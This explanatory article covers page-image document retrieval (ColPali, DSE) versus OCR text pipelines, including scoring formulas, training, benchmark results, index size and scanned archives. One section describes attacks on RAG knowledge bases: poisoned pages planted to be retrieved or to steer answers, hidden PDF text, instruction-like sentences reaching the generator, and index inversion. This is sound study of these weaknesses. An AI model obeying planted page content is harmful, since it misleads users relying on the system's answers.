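# Retrieving documents as page images: how it works and how its weaknesses compare with text retrieval

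## Page images and extracted text as two ways to build a knowledge base

Document retrieval means finding the documents or pages in a large collection that are relevant to a user's query. Search engines depend on it, and so do the question-answering systems that companies build over their manuals, contracts and reports. The collection that such a system searches is its knowledge base. Much of this material comes as PDF files, slides and scans, which convey part of their meaning through tables, charts and layout.

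The long-established way to search such files is a text pipeline, which extracts the text from each document, cuts it into passages and indexes them. The extraction is done either by parsing the file or by optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns a picture of text into characters). Page-image retrieval skips this step and encodes a stored picture of each page directly. Faysse, Sibille and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *ColPali*, with a retriever of the same name, and Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding*, with a retriever called DSE. Ma and colleagues argue that extraction needs separate, imperfect tools for every kind of file and disrupts the page's layout, where the size and position of an element may show how much it matters.

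Both kinds of system work in two phases. Indexing happens in advance, once per document, and can be slow. Querying happens while the user waits.

### One page through the text pipeline

Suppose a water company loads its annual report into a knowledge base. Page 14 has a paragraph about ageing pipes, a table of water losses by district and year, and a bar chart of monthly consumption with no figures printed on the bars. One user asks what share of its water the Northern district lost in 2024, and the answer, 11.8%, is in the table. Another asks in which month consumption peaked, which can only be found from the chart.

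The first step is to extract the text. If someone exported the report from a word processor, the PDF has a text layer that records the characters on the page and their positions, and a parser can copy it exactly. A scanned report may have only pixels, so OCR has to recover the characters, with some errors. Either method usually reproduces the paragraph well. The table comes out as a run of words and numbers ("Northern 14.2 12.9 11.8 Eastern 9.7") unless another program detects the grid and rebuilds it. The software extracts the chart's title and the names of the months, but not the heights of the bars, because they aren't characters.

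The builders of a text pipeline decide how it treats tables and charts, and their choice affects any comparison. Faysse and colleagues built three versions with Unstructured, an off-the-shelf parsing tool. The simplest kept running text and dropped tables and figures as noise. The second also ran OCR on tables, charts and images and indexed the output. In the third, a commercial AI model wrote a description of each table and figure, which was then indexed. Only the third version could handle the question about the peak month, and only if the description named that month. It may not, because the researchers' prompt asked for a qualitative summary.

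The pipeline then cuts the text into passages, by length or along the document's headings. Cuts at a fixed length can split a table or a caption, as Zhang, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out in *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks*. If a cut falls just below the header row on page 14, the number 11.8 ends up in a passage that doesn't contain "2024". Some text pipelines avoid this by leaving pages whole. In *ViDoRe V3*, a benchmark for both kinds of retrieval, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) gave their text retrievers each page as one piece of Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and tables). *SDS KoPub VDR* (2025), a benchmark of Korean public documents, also uses one text per page.

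What remains is to score each passage against the query. The older method counts words. BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s and that is still the standard baseline, treats a passage as a bag of words whose order does not matter. The system keeps an inverted index, which lists for every word the passages that contain it, so it only has to score passages that share a word with the query. For a query *Q* and a passage *D*:

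$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f*ₜ is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the passage, |*D*| is the passage's length, *L* is the average passage length, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(*t*) gives rare words more weight. In one common version, a word that occurs in 5 of 1,000 passages has a weight of about 5.2, and a word that occurs in 500 of them has a weight of about 0.7. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, three count as about 1.57, and the value stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. BM25's weakness is that it depends on shared vocabulary, so a passage that contains only the word "losses" scores zero for the query word "leakage".

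Embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Training adjusts the network until a query and a passage that answers it get lists that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths:

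$$\text{Sim}(Q,D)=\frac{V_q\cdot V_d}{\|V_q\|\,\|V_d\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). With lists of only two numbers, a query at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to a passage at (4, 3) and 0 to a passage at (4, −3). The system embeds all passages in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks the passages by similarity. "Leakage" can now match "losses", but the individual numbers have no readable meaning, so nobody can check an embedding to see whether it still contains the figure 11.8.

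### The same page as a picture

Page-image retrieval begins with software rendering each page as a PDF viewer would and saving it as an image, with paragraphs, tables and charts all in place. The system then resizes the image to the dimensions its encoder accepts and divides it into patches, which are small squares of, for example, 14 by 14 pixels.

The encoder is usually a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text as input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder that converts image patches into lists of the same form, so the model can process patches and tokens in one sequence. After training on pictures paired with text, it can describe a chart or answer a question about a scanned form. A retriever uses the model's internal lists of numbers as embeddings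 instead of having it write text. The system encodes the query with the same model and ranks pages by comparing embeddings. DSE keeps one embedding per page, while ColPali keeps one per patch and scores each page by adding up the best match for each query token, a method called late interaction or MaxSim.

The unit of search is now the page, which has the advantage that a person chose where it ends. Zhang and colleagues define a page's relevance as a function of the query, the page and the document around it, and they observe that most existing systems ignore the document and score each page alone. If the water company's table continues onto page 15 without repeating its header row, such a system cannot connect the two parts.

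### From a ranked list to an answer

A search engine can stop at the ranked list. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a second model, the generator, receives the user's question together with the top few results and writes an answer from them. The aim is to base the answer on the documents and to rely less on whatever the model absorbed in training. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, describe the page-image version as a retrieval step followed by a generation step. In simplified notation:

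$$P_k(q)=\{\text{the }k\text{ pages }p\text{ with the highest }S(q,p)\},\qquad a=G(q,P_k(q))$$

The score *S* measures the similarity between the embeddings of the query *q* and a page image *p*. The retriever computes this score for every page in the knowledge base and returns the *k* pages that score highest. The generator *G* then produces the answer *a* from the query and those pages. The number *k* is small compared with the size of the knowledge base, often between one and a few dozen.

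A system can search pages in one form and pass them to the generator in another. Loison and colleagues tested text alone, images alone, and a hybrid that combined the top five results from a text retriever with the top five page images from a visual one, keeping any duplicates. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched page images and then gave the generator either those images alone or the same images with extracted text. "Image" and "text" can therefore describe the search step, the reading step or both, and a comparison of the two methods is clear only when readers know which step changed.

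### How researchers score a ranking

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant pages that appear among the top *k* results. If four pages are relevant and three of them are in the top five, recall@5 is 0.75. When a query has more relevant pages than *k*, even a perfect ranking scores below 1, so *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) uses a capped version that divides by *k* instead. Others use "recall" for a score that marks each question as a success or a failure. Xia and colleagues count a success only if every relevant page is among the top results, while Shereen and colleagues require only one. The example above would score 0 under Xia's definition and 1 under Shereen's. All these definitions agree when each query has a single relevant page, as in the first version of the ViDoRe benchmark, which Faysse and colleagues released with ColPali.

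Recall ignores order within the top *k*, but normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@5, accounts for it. Each relevant page in the top five adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the sum is divided by the sum for the best possible order. If the only relevant page comes third, nDCG@5 is 1/log₂4, or 0.5; if it comes first, the score is 1. The grades can also reflect degrees of relevance. Annotators for *ViDoRe V3*, for example, rated pages as not relevant, critically relevant or fully relevant.

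*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) measures attacks by success@k, the share of targeted queries for which at least one planted document appears among the top *k* results. If a planted page reaches the top ten for 30 of 200 targeted queries, success@10 is 0.15. Ordinary recall can miss such an attack, because a planted page that takes first place and pushes the right page to second leaves recall@5 unchanged.

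### Where information drops out or gets in

A PDF's text layer is separate from its visible page, and the two can differ. A file can contain white characters on a white background, or characters outside the visible area. A parser extracts these with the rest of the text, although a person looking at the page would notice nothing odd. Rendering the page as an image leaves them out, because the image contains only what the page shows. Conversely, words inside a pasted photograph appear in the image but are missing from the text layer.

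OCR works from pixels, so it leaves out invisible characters, but it introduces recognition errors. *Beyond Bag-of-Patches* (2026) lists wrong reading order, misaligned boxes, missing captions and unparsed figures among them. If OCR turns 11.8 into 77.8, the wrong number goes into the index, and a generator that receives only text has nothing to check it against. Even a perfect transcript would omit some evidence. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) gives spatial relations and graphical trends as examples, and the peak in the water company's chart is another.

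Page-image retrieval can lose a number when the image resolution is too low. ColPali takes each page at 448 by 448 pixels. For an A4 sheet, that is about 38 pixels per vertical inch, so a line of 10-point type is only about five pixels tall. DSE resizes pages to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels by default, which makes the same line about sixteen pixels tall. As resolution falls, footnotes and dense tables are the first to become hard to read.

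Both systems then use an encoder to compress each passage or page into a limited set of numbers, called an embedding. Details that had little effect on the encoder's training may be barely represented in the embedding. An attacker can also exploit the encoder by choosing words or the shades of individual pixels solely for their effect on the embedding, regardless of what a human reader would make of them.

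The index holds the embeddings, usually with a link from each one to the passage or page image it was computed from. Builders often compress the index to save space, which loses some detail. If a document changes and nobody re-indexes it, the old version stays in the search results. The index can also leak confidential information, because embeddings carry information about the pages they were computed from.

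Last, the generator can miss evidence that the retriever delivered. Xia and colleagues call this the retrieval-reading gap and treat it as distinct from bad search. The generator can also draw on content it should ignore, because everything on a retrieved page becomes part of its input, including any false figure or sentence phrased as an instruction.

### What an attacker may be able to do

Studies of attacks on knowledge bases differ mainly in what they allow the attacker to do. Most commonly, they assume he can add a document. Corpus poisoning means planting documents so that the system retrieves them or answers differently because of them. Shereen and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could do this. An insider may have permission to put files into a company's collection, or an outsider may publish a page where the company's crawler will pick it up. They limit their attacker to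 a single page image, which is harder to notice than many, and give him no control over what users type.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the queries, and Zhuang and colleagues distinguish three cases. The attacker may have the exact queries he wants to influence, he may have a sample of similar queries, such as an old query log, or he may know neither the queries nor the documents the system serves.

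In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and can calculate how each small change to a document would change its score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but can still build the page against a substitute model and hope that the effect carries over, or use a commercial image generator to produce a suitable page. White-box access is plausible because the weights of ColPali and DSE are free to download. However, a RAG system contains at least two models, and an attacker may well have the retriever's weights but not the generator's.

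An attacker who copies the database of embeddings, for instance from a backup or a hosting provider, does not need to plant anything. The attacker may instead attempt index inversion, which means reconstructing a document from its stored embeddings. This does not change search results, so the theft would not affect recall or success@k.

An attacker who plants pages can also choose between targeted and universal attacks. A targeted attack aims at one query or a few. For example, a planted page with a false figure might come up only when someone asks about losses in the Northern district. A universal attack aims at every query and suits an attacker who wants to make the system useless. Either kind can be white-box or black-box. To change an answer, the planted page must meet two conditions described by Shereen and colleagues. Under the retrieval condition, which is the only one Success@k measures,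 the retriever must return the page for the chosen queries. Under the generation condition, the generator must produce the response the attacker wants when given that page.

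## How ColPali and DSE encode and rank page images

ColPali and DSE both date from mid-2024 and process a page in nearly the same way. The main difference is that ColPali keeps about a thousand embeddings per page, while DSE keeps one. The extra embeddings help ColPali match small details but make its index much larger.

### From pixels to the language model

Ma and colleagues built DSE on Phi-3-vision, an open vision-language model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Its vision encoder accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides each into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder represents each patch as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which adjust each list based on the others. The numbers for a patch that contains half a letter can therefore reflect the whole word.

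At that size, though, each patch of a full page covers several words. DSE uses a larger page image, 1,344 pixels on each side, and cuts it into 16 sub-images that it encodes separately, so a single letter spans about two patches. It also encodes a small version of the whole page to capture the overall layout. Each of these 17 images produces 576 lists, for a total of 9,792. DSE then joins the lists in groups of four and converts each group into one, so the language model receives 2,448.

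Cropping a page into sub-images improves the search but slows indexing. In Ma and colleagues' test on questions about Wikipedia pages, the top ten results included a page with the answer for 62.0% of questions without cropping and 73.7% with 16 sub-images. Encoding speed fell from 12.2 to 4.3 pages per second on one H100 graphics processor. Ma and colleagues suggest 4 or 9 sub-images as a good compromise.

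ColPali encodes the whole page without cropping it. It is built on PaliGemma-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that joins the SigLIP vision encoder to the Gemma-2B language model. A page image of 448 by 448 pixels is divided into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, and the language model receives all 1,024 of them. Lower resolution hurts ColPali too. When Faysse and colleagues trained a version on images of 224 by 224 pixels, its average score on their benchmark fell from 81.3 to 56.5. On Shift, which consists of French environmental reports and has the most text per page, the score fell from 73.2 to 20.4.

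### One embedding or a thousand

DSE adds a short question ("What is shown in this image?") and an end marker after the page image. In Phi-3-vision's language model, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so only the end marker can draw on the whole sequence. DSE uses the last layer's output at the end marker as the page's single embedding. It processes the user's query with the same language model and takes the query embedding from the query's end marker. The page's score is the cosine similarity between the page and query embeddings.

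ColPali keeps the output at every position. In PaliGemma, each image position can draw on all the others, so every patch's output can reflect the rest of the page. Faysse and colleagues added a projection layer that reduces each output to 128 numbers. A brief instruction to describe the image adds six more embeddings, for a total of 1,030 per page. The query gets one embedding per token, plus five from placeholder tokens that the model learns to use in training. The placeholders made no significant difference on English documents but raised the score on Shift by almost ten points.

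To compare many query embeddings with many page embeddings, ColPali uses MaxSim. Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced this method in 2020 with ColBERT, a text retriever. The name "late interaction" refers to the fact that the query and the page meet only at the end, after separate encoding. For a query *q* with *N*_q embeddings and a page *p* with *N*_p embeddings:

$$S(q,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\;\max_{1\le j\le N_p}\;\langle E_q^{(i)},E_p^{(j)}\rangle$$

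The angle brackets stand for the dot product. For each query embedding, the system computes its dot product with every page embedding and keeps only the largest. The page's score is the sum of these largest values.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows how this differs from averaging. The query has embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which might stand for "Northern" and "2024". Page A has three patches, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Page B also has three patches, all with the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

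| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Best match for (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **MaxSim score** | **2.0** | **1.4** |
| Dot product of the averages | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cosine similarity of the averages | 0.95 | 0.99 |

MaxSim ranks page A first because it has an exact match for each part of the query. Page A's third patch points in a different direction, but it doesn't lower the score because it is never the best match. If the system averages each side's embeddings first, the query becomes (0.5, 0.5), page A becomes about (0.13, 0.07) and page B stays at (0.8, 0.6). Page B now ranks first by either measure because the whole page is roughly on the subject, even though nothing on it matches either part of the query exactly. In a real knowledge base, page A could be a crowded page with the right figure in one table cell, and page B a general introduction to the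 same topic.

DSE represents each page with one list of numbers, which it takes from the end marker instead of averaging the patches. Training can help that list retain important details, but it still has to cover every detail a user might ask about.

MaxSim ignores where on the page the matches are, so shuffling the patch embeddings would not change the score. "Northern" could match a map label at the top of the page and "2024" a date in the footer, and the page would score as well as one with both in the same table. Each embedding already contains some information about the surrounding page, which partly makes up for this. MaxSim also determines what an attacker has to do to get a planted page retrieved.

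Since the score is a sum of individual matches, developers can see which parts of the page contributed to it. Faysse and colleagues drew heat maps of the patches that matched each query token. For the word "hour" in a question about electricity generation, the map highlighted the words "hourly" and "hours" and the chart's horizontal axis, which showed the hours of the day. Some blank white patches also scored highly. The researchers believe the model uses these patches to store information about the whole image, so a highlighted patch doesn't always mark the evidence.

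### Training on queries and pages

A vision-language model starts out trained to write text about images, and its internal numbers don't place a question near the page that answers it. Both teams corrected this with contrastive training. They gave the model a query, a page that answers it and some pages that don't, and adjusted the weights so that the right page scored higher than the others. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is for DSE:

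$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{Sim}(Q,D^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{i}e^{\text{Sim}(Q,D_i)/\tau}}$$

*D*⁺ is the right page, and the sum runs over the right page and all the wrong ones. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.02, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity. Suppose there is one wrong page, with a similarity of 0.50. If the right page has a similarity of 0.51, the fraction is about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the right page has a similarity of 0.60, the fraction is 0.99 and the loss is almost zero, so harder cases have more effect on training.

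ColPali's loss compares the right page only with the highest-scoring wrong page. If their MaxSim scores are *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ respectively, the loss for one query is log(1 + exp(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺)). In the example above, the loss would be about 0.44 if page A were the right page and 1.04 if page B were.

The choice of wrong pages in training affects what a model learns. For Wikipedia, Ma and colleagues ran each training question through BM25 and took the top 50 results. They counted a page as right if its text contained the answer and used the rest as wrong pages, which were hard to tell from the right one because BM25 had also ranked them highly. This gave them 49,095 training examples. ColPali's wrong pages are the ones that belong to other queries in the same batch of 32.

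ColPali's training set has 118,695 pairs of queries and pages, all in English. About 63% come from existing question-answering datasets. The rest pair pages from web PDFs with questions written by Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial vision-language model. Further training can adapt the retriever to a particular type of document. When Faysse and colleagues added 1,552 examples based on French tables, the score on their French table dataset rose by 2.6 points, with no loss elsewhere.

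### The results of 2024

Ma and colleagues tested DSE on 1.27 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages and on about 50,000 slides. On Wikipedia, its first result contained the answer for 46.2% of questions, compared with 29.5% for BM25. But a text retriever they trained from the same language model reached 50.6%. These pages are mostly text, and the text version came from Wikipedia's own source files, so it had no OCR errors. The test may also have been a little unfair to DSE, since answers counted only if they appeared in the extracted main text. The researchers checked 50 of DSE's apparent failures by hand, and in 7 of them the screenshot had the answer in a caption or table.

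On the slides, where the text came from OCR, DSE scored 75.3 on nDCG@10 and the best text retriever scored 59.3 (here and below, nDCG is multiplied by 100). Ma and colleagues also looked at 50 questions where DSE found the slide and the text retriever missed it. Accurate OCR text would have been enough for 22 of them, while the other 28 depended on something visual.

Faysse and colleagues tested ColPali on the first version of ViDoRe, which has ten datasets. Five reuse existing collections of questions about scans, infographics, figures and tables. The other five each have 1,000 pages on one topic and 100 queries. They compared ColPali with text pipelines that used either BM25 or BGE-M3, a neural text retriever. They also trained BiPali, a version of ColPali that averages the patch outputs into one embedding.

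| nDCG@5 in 2024 | All ten datasets | Scientific figures (ArxivQA) | French tables (TabFQuAD) | French reports (Shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, BM25 | 65.5 | 31.6 | 46.5 | 64.3 |
| OCR, BGE-M3 | 66.1 | 31.4 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Captions, BM25 | 65.1 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 60.9 |
| Captions, BGE-M3 | 67.0 | 35.7 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| BiPali | 58.8 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| ColPali | 81.3 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

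ColPali's average score was 14.3 points above that of the best text pipeline, with the largest lead on figures, but it only tied with BGE-M3 on the text-heavy Shift reports. The clearest evidence for MaxSim is the comparison with BiPali, which has the same base and training data but averages its embeddings into one. BiPali scored 22.5 points lower than ColPali and did worse than every text pipeline on average. DSE would not necessarily have matched BiPali's score of 58.8, because it makes its single embedding differently. MaxSim also needs suitable embeddings. When the researchers applied it to SigLIP without a language model, the average score was 2.5.

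Some of ColPali's lead could come from its training data, because four of the ten datasets also supplied training examples, and the researchers did not train BGE-M3 on any of them. To check this, they trained another version of ColPali only on a different collection. It averaged 79.1, so the overlap accounts for only a small part of the gap. A more serious limitation is that Claude 3 Sonnet generated the queries for the topical datasets from the pages themselves. Real users usually write their queries without having seen the page, so their wording may be further from it.

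ColPali also indexed pages much faster, taking 0.39 seconds per page on an NVIDIA L4 graphics processor. The text pipeline with captions took 7.22 seconds: 0.81 for detecting the layout, 2.67 for OCR, 3.71 for writing captions and 0.03 for computing embeddings. Without captions it would have taken about 3.5 seconds, nine times as long as ColPali. Encoding a query was slightly slower with ColPali, at about 30 milliseconds compared with 22 for BGE-M3, and MaxSim scoring added about one millisecond for every 1,000 pages. At that rate, scoring a million pages would take about a second, so large collections need search software that avoids scoring every page.

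### Harder benchmarks and newer models

The first version of ViDoRe soon became too easy. Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025) reported in *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* that the top models had passed 90, which left little room to tell them apart. *DistilVDR* (2026) also describes the first version as saturated. The second version, introduced in *ViDoRe Benchmark V2*, has four new datasets, some questions that require several documents, and "blind contextual querying", in which the people or models writing the queries get only limited information about a document so they can't copy its wording. *NanoVDR* (2026) reports that the best scores on this version are 59 to 65.

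For the third version, Loison and colleagues collected 26,000 pages in ten datasets, covering subjects from finance to industrial maintenance. The documents are in English or French, and each of the 3,099 queries is available in six languages. Many of the query writers worked from summaries. A vision-language model first picked out pages that might be relevant, and human annotators then judged them. The annotation took 12,000 hours. Two of the ten datasets are private, so that developers can't tune their models to them.

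ColPali averages 43.1 nDCG@10 on this version, slightly below the 43.8 of Qwen3-0.6B, a text retriever with 0.6 billion parameters. The best text retriever reached 51.0 and the best page-image retriever 59.8. BM25 dropped to 20.3, but the average includes queries in languages other than the document's, and a German question shares few words with an English page. BM25 should do better than this for people who search in the language of their documents.

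Jina-v4 gives the fairest comparison between text and images in these results because it can encode either. It averaged 57.6 on page images and 50.4 on the text of the same pages, and it scored higher with images on all ten datasets. The gap was largest for industrial maintenance, at 12 points, and smallest for physics, at 3. Storing several embeddings per page still seems to help. ColNomic-7B, which uses MaxSim, scored 57.4, while the single-vector Nomic-7B scored 49.0.

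A text pipeline got the highest score in the study by Loison and colleagues. They added a reranker, a second model that examines the query together with each of the top results and reorders them. This raised Jina-v4's text score from 50.4 to 63.6. An image reranker raised its image score only from 57.6 to 57.8 and made the results worse on several datasets. The likely reason is that text rerankers are better developed, so the difference reflects the available tools more than whether text or images hold more useful information.

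Since then, retrievers built on newer vision-language models have almost closed that gap without reranking. Many use Qwen3-VL, an open family of models. One is Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which resizes each page to fit patches of 32 by 32 pixels and stores 320 numbers for each patch, as Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, describe. The model card for *colqwen3.5 4.5B v3*, a similar retriever, reproduces the ViDoRe v3 leaderboard as it stood on April 20, 2026:

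| Model | Average | Eight public datasets | Two private datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| nemotron-colembed-vl-8b-v2 | 63.42 | 63.54 | 62.92 |
| webAI-ColVec1-9b | 63.00 | 64.45 | 57.20 |
| webAI-ColVec1-4b | 62.22 | 63.39 | 57.55 |

Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B was fourth, with 61.59. The private datasets affect the ranking because WebAI's larger model leads on the public ones but scores seven points lower on the private ones, while NVIDIA's Nemotron model barely drops. This could be because developers can practise on public data, or because the private datasets are harder for some models. NVIDIA announced its first place in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, and three of the benchmark's ten authors work at NVIDIA, so its lead is not an entirely independent result.

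Smaller models have improved as well. *NeoMME* (2026) presents two late-interaction retrievers with 0.26 and 0.8 billion parameters that score 52.3 and 55.6 on ViDoRe v3. The smaller one scores about nine points higher than ColPali with less than a tenth as many parameters.

### Storage and token pooling

Each page is encoded only once, but its index entry takes up space as long as the page stays in the knowledge base. The index also has to be quick to access, which usually means keeping much of it in memory. The table shows how much space different retrievers need for embeddings or, for BM25, word counts.

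| Retriever | What it stores per page | Size per page | Size per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word counts | 1.56 KB | 1.6 GB |
| BGE-M3 | A few passage embeddings | 8.6 KB | 8.6 GB |
| Single-vector retriever | 4,096 numbers | 16.4 KB | 16.4 GB |
| ColPali | 1,030 × 128 numbers | 257.5 KB | About 260 GB |
| Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B | About 1,000 × 320 numbers | 640 KB | 640 GB |
| nemotron-colembed-vl-8b-v2 | About 1,000 × 4,096 numbers | 8.2 MB | 8.2 TB |

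Faysse and colleagues measured the sizes for BM25, BGE-M3 and ColPali, and the single-vector figure comes from *DistilVDR*. The last two rows are calculations that assume two bytes per number and a thousand embeddings per page, which is typical of late-interaction retrievers. On that basis, the leading model of April 2026 needs about 30 times as much space as ColPali and 500 times as much as a single-vector retriever. A system that shows page images to users or passes them to a generator must also store the images.

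Token pooling shrinks the index by grouping very similar embeddings on the same page and replacing each group with its average. Benjamin Clavié and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for text retrievers. Much of a typical page is blank, and its white patches have similar embeddings, so merging them loses little. In the earlier example, page B's three identical patches could become one without changing its score. A pool factor of 3 keeps a third of the embeddings, which would shrink ColPali's index to about 86 KB per page. Faysse and colleagues found that ColPali retained 97.8% of its retrieval performance at this setting.

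The loss is larger on pages where most patches differ from one another. Suppose page A is reduced to two embeddings. Pooling would merge (1, 0) and (0, 1) because they are the most similar pair. If the system scales their average back to length 1, the result is about (0.71, 0.71). Page A's score then drops from 2.0 to 1.41, almost the same as page B's, because the exact matches are gone. Faysse and colleagues saw this effect on the dense Shift reports, where the loss was larger than on the other datasets.

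Token pooling falls behind other methods when compression is stronger. *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings For Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) compares several ways to reduce a page to between 2 and 64 embeddings. With 64 embeddings per page, token pooling scored 73.1 on ArxivQA, compared with 82.7 without compression. K-means, a standard clustering method, scored 79.4, and the paper's own trained method scored 81.2. On DocVQA, a collection of scanned industry documents, token pooling scored 38.7 and k-means scored 46.0. With only two embeddings per page, token pooling scored higher than k-means on both datasets, but every method had lost much of its accuracy.

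Builders can also make the index 16 times smaller by storing each number in one bit instead of 16. Combined with a pool factor of 3, this would bring ColPali down to about 5.4 KB per page, less than BGE-M3 needs at full precision. Builders would need to test the effect on accuracy with their own documents, especially if they are dense. Liu and colleagues tested pooling for another purpose, to protect against the reconstruction of pages from a stolen index.

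A third option is to encode fewer images. *DocPC* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the first four pages of a document in a two-by-two grid and encodes the grid as one image. This cut storage by a factor of 10.1. On the paper's own benchmark, where the task is to find whole documents, the method scored 44.09 nDCG@5, compared with 38.91 for the best system that indexed every page. The method suits a user who wants to find a report on water losses, but it would be of little use for finding a table on page 14, because that page is never encoded.

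### From retrieved pages to answers

In their paper on DSE, Ma and colleagues suggested passing the retrieved screenshots to a vision-language model, with no text extraction at any stage. VisRAG, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. Its generator can use the chart or table itself instead of a transcription.

Loison and colleagues measured how much this helps on ViDoRe v3. Hard questions were those that none of six language models could answer without documents. With the same retriever, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54.5% of these correctly when given page images and 51.7% when given the text of the same pages. The hybrid of text and images reached 54.7%. Across all questions, the text pipeline with a reranker scored slightly higher than page images, at 64.9% against 64.5%. Another language model judged the answers, and differences this small could easily change with a different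 judge or generator.

Better retrieval would make a larger difference. When Loison and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro images of exactly the pages that annotators had marked as relevant, it answered 64.7% of the hard questions correctly, about ten points more than with the best retrieval system. The models were also poor at showing where an answer came from. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro and an open Qwen3-VL model to draw boxes around their evidence, then measured the overlap with boxes drawn by people on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-VL scored 0.09 and Gemini 0.07, while the overlap between two human annotators was typically 0.60.

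## Where each pipeline fails on poor scans and hard layouts

Most retrieval benchmarks use clean pages, but real archives also hold faded photocopies, stamped forms and tables scanned sideways. Both text and page-image retrieval have trouble with these pages. OCR makes more mistakes on them, and blur or noise alters the patches that a page-image retriever embeds.

A poor scan or hard layout can cause two kinds of error in either system: a retrieval error, where the right page is missing from the top results, or a reading error, where the generator receives the right page and still answers wrongly. A better retriever can't fix a reading error, so builders can't tell what to repair from the share of correct answers alone.

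### Real scans from a government archive

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compares an image retriever with a text pipeline on the same real documents from the US Department of Energy's research archive. The documents include papers, technical reports, memos, slides and handwritten notes. Two annotators sorted them into four quality levels: digital originals, clean scans, scans with blur or faded text, and almost illegible pages. The researchers dropped blank pages, cover sheets and other pages with little content, which left 4,196 documents. They didn't degrade any pages artificially, so each level contains different documents.

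The image retriever was ColQwen2, a successor to ColPali that also stores one embedding per patch. One version of the text pipeline extracted text with Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 90 billion parameters, and the other used Nougat, a much smaller OCR model made for scientific papers. In both versions, a Qwen2 text model converted each transcription into a single embedding. The researchers used all the models without further training. Llama 3.3 wrote ten questions per document, and a retriever succeeded on a question if it returned that document among its top five results.

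| Recall@5 | Questions | ColQwen2 (images) | Nougat (text) | Llama 3.2 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital originals | 11,190 | 40.6% | 30.1% | 64.2% |
| Clean scans | 19,154 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| Blurred or faded scans | 6,864 | 30.0% | 40.9% | 61.0% |
| Almost illegible pages | 4,748 | 31.1% | 30.1% | 59.3% |
| All | 41,956 | 35.5% | 37.7% | 63.6% |

With Llama 3.2 as the OCR model, the text pipeline led ColQwen2 by 24 to 31 points at every level of page quality. It also lost less between the digital originals and the worst pages, about 5 points compared with 9 for ColQwen2. With Nougat, the text pipeline trailed ColQwen2 on the digital originals, led on the two middle levels, and was about equal on the worst pages. Changing only the OCR model from Nougat to Llama 3.2 nearly doubled the text pipeline's recall on the worst pages.

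The decline from level to level is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of the questions on digital originals concern slides. When Most and colleagues removed the slides, ColQwen2's recall on digital originals fell from 40.6% to 28.3%, below its recall on almost illegible pages. Llama 3.2's score also fell, from 64.2% to 53.2%, while Nougat's rose from 30.1% to 39.8%. The type of document therefore mattered at least as much as the quality of the scan.

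The researchers' method of writing questions probably helped the text pipeline. Llama 3.3 accepts only text, so it must have written the questions from a transcription. It could not ask about the shape of a curve unless the transcription described it. If Llama 3.2 produced the transcription, a misread name or number could have appeared in both the question and the index, and the two would match. This would matter most on the almost illegible pages. The text pipeline also had a far larger model, which took six seconds per document to extract the text. Most and colleagues acknowledge the difference in size and argue that builders commonly use models of these sizes for the two tasks.

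The researchers also tested how well a language model answered questions from the pages each pipeline retrieved. The model read the OCR text of those pages, even when ColQwen2 had found them as images. Its answers contained 25.6% of the words in the reference answers with the text pipeline and 21.0% with ColQwen2. Because the model read text in both cases, this gap comes from retrieval errors and doesn't measure how well a model reads a damaged image.

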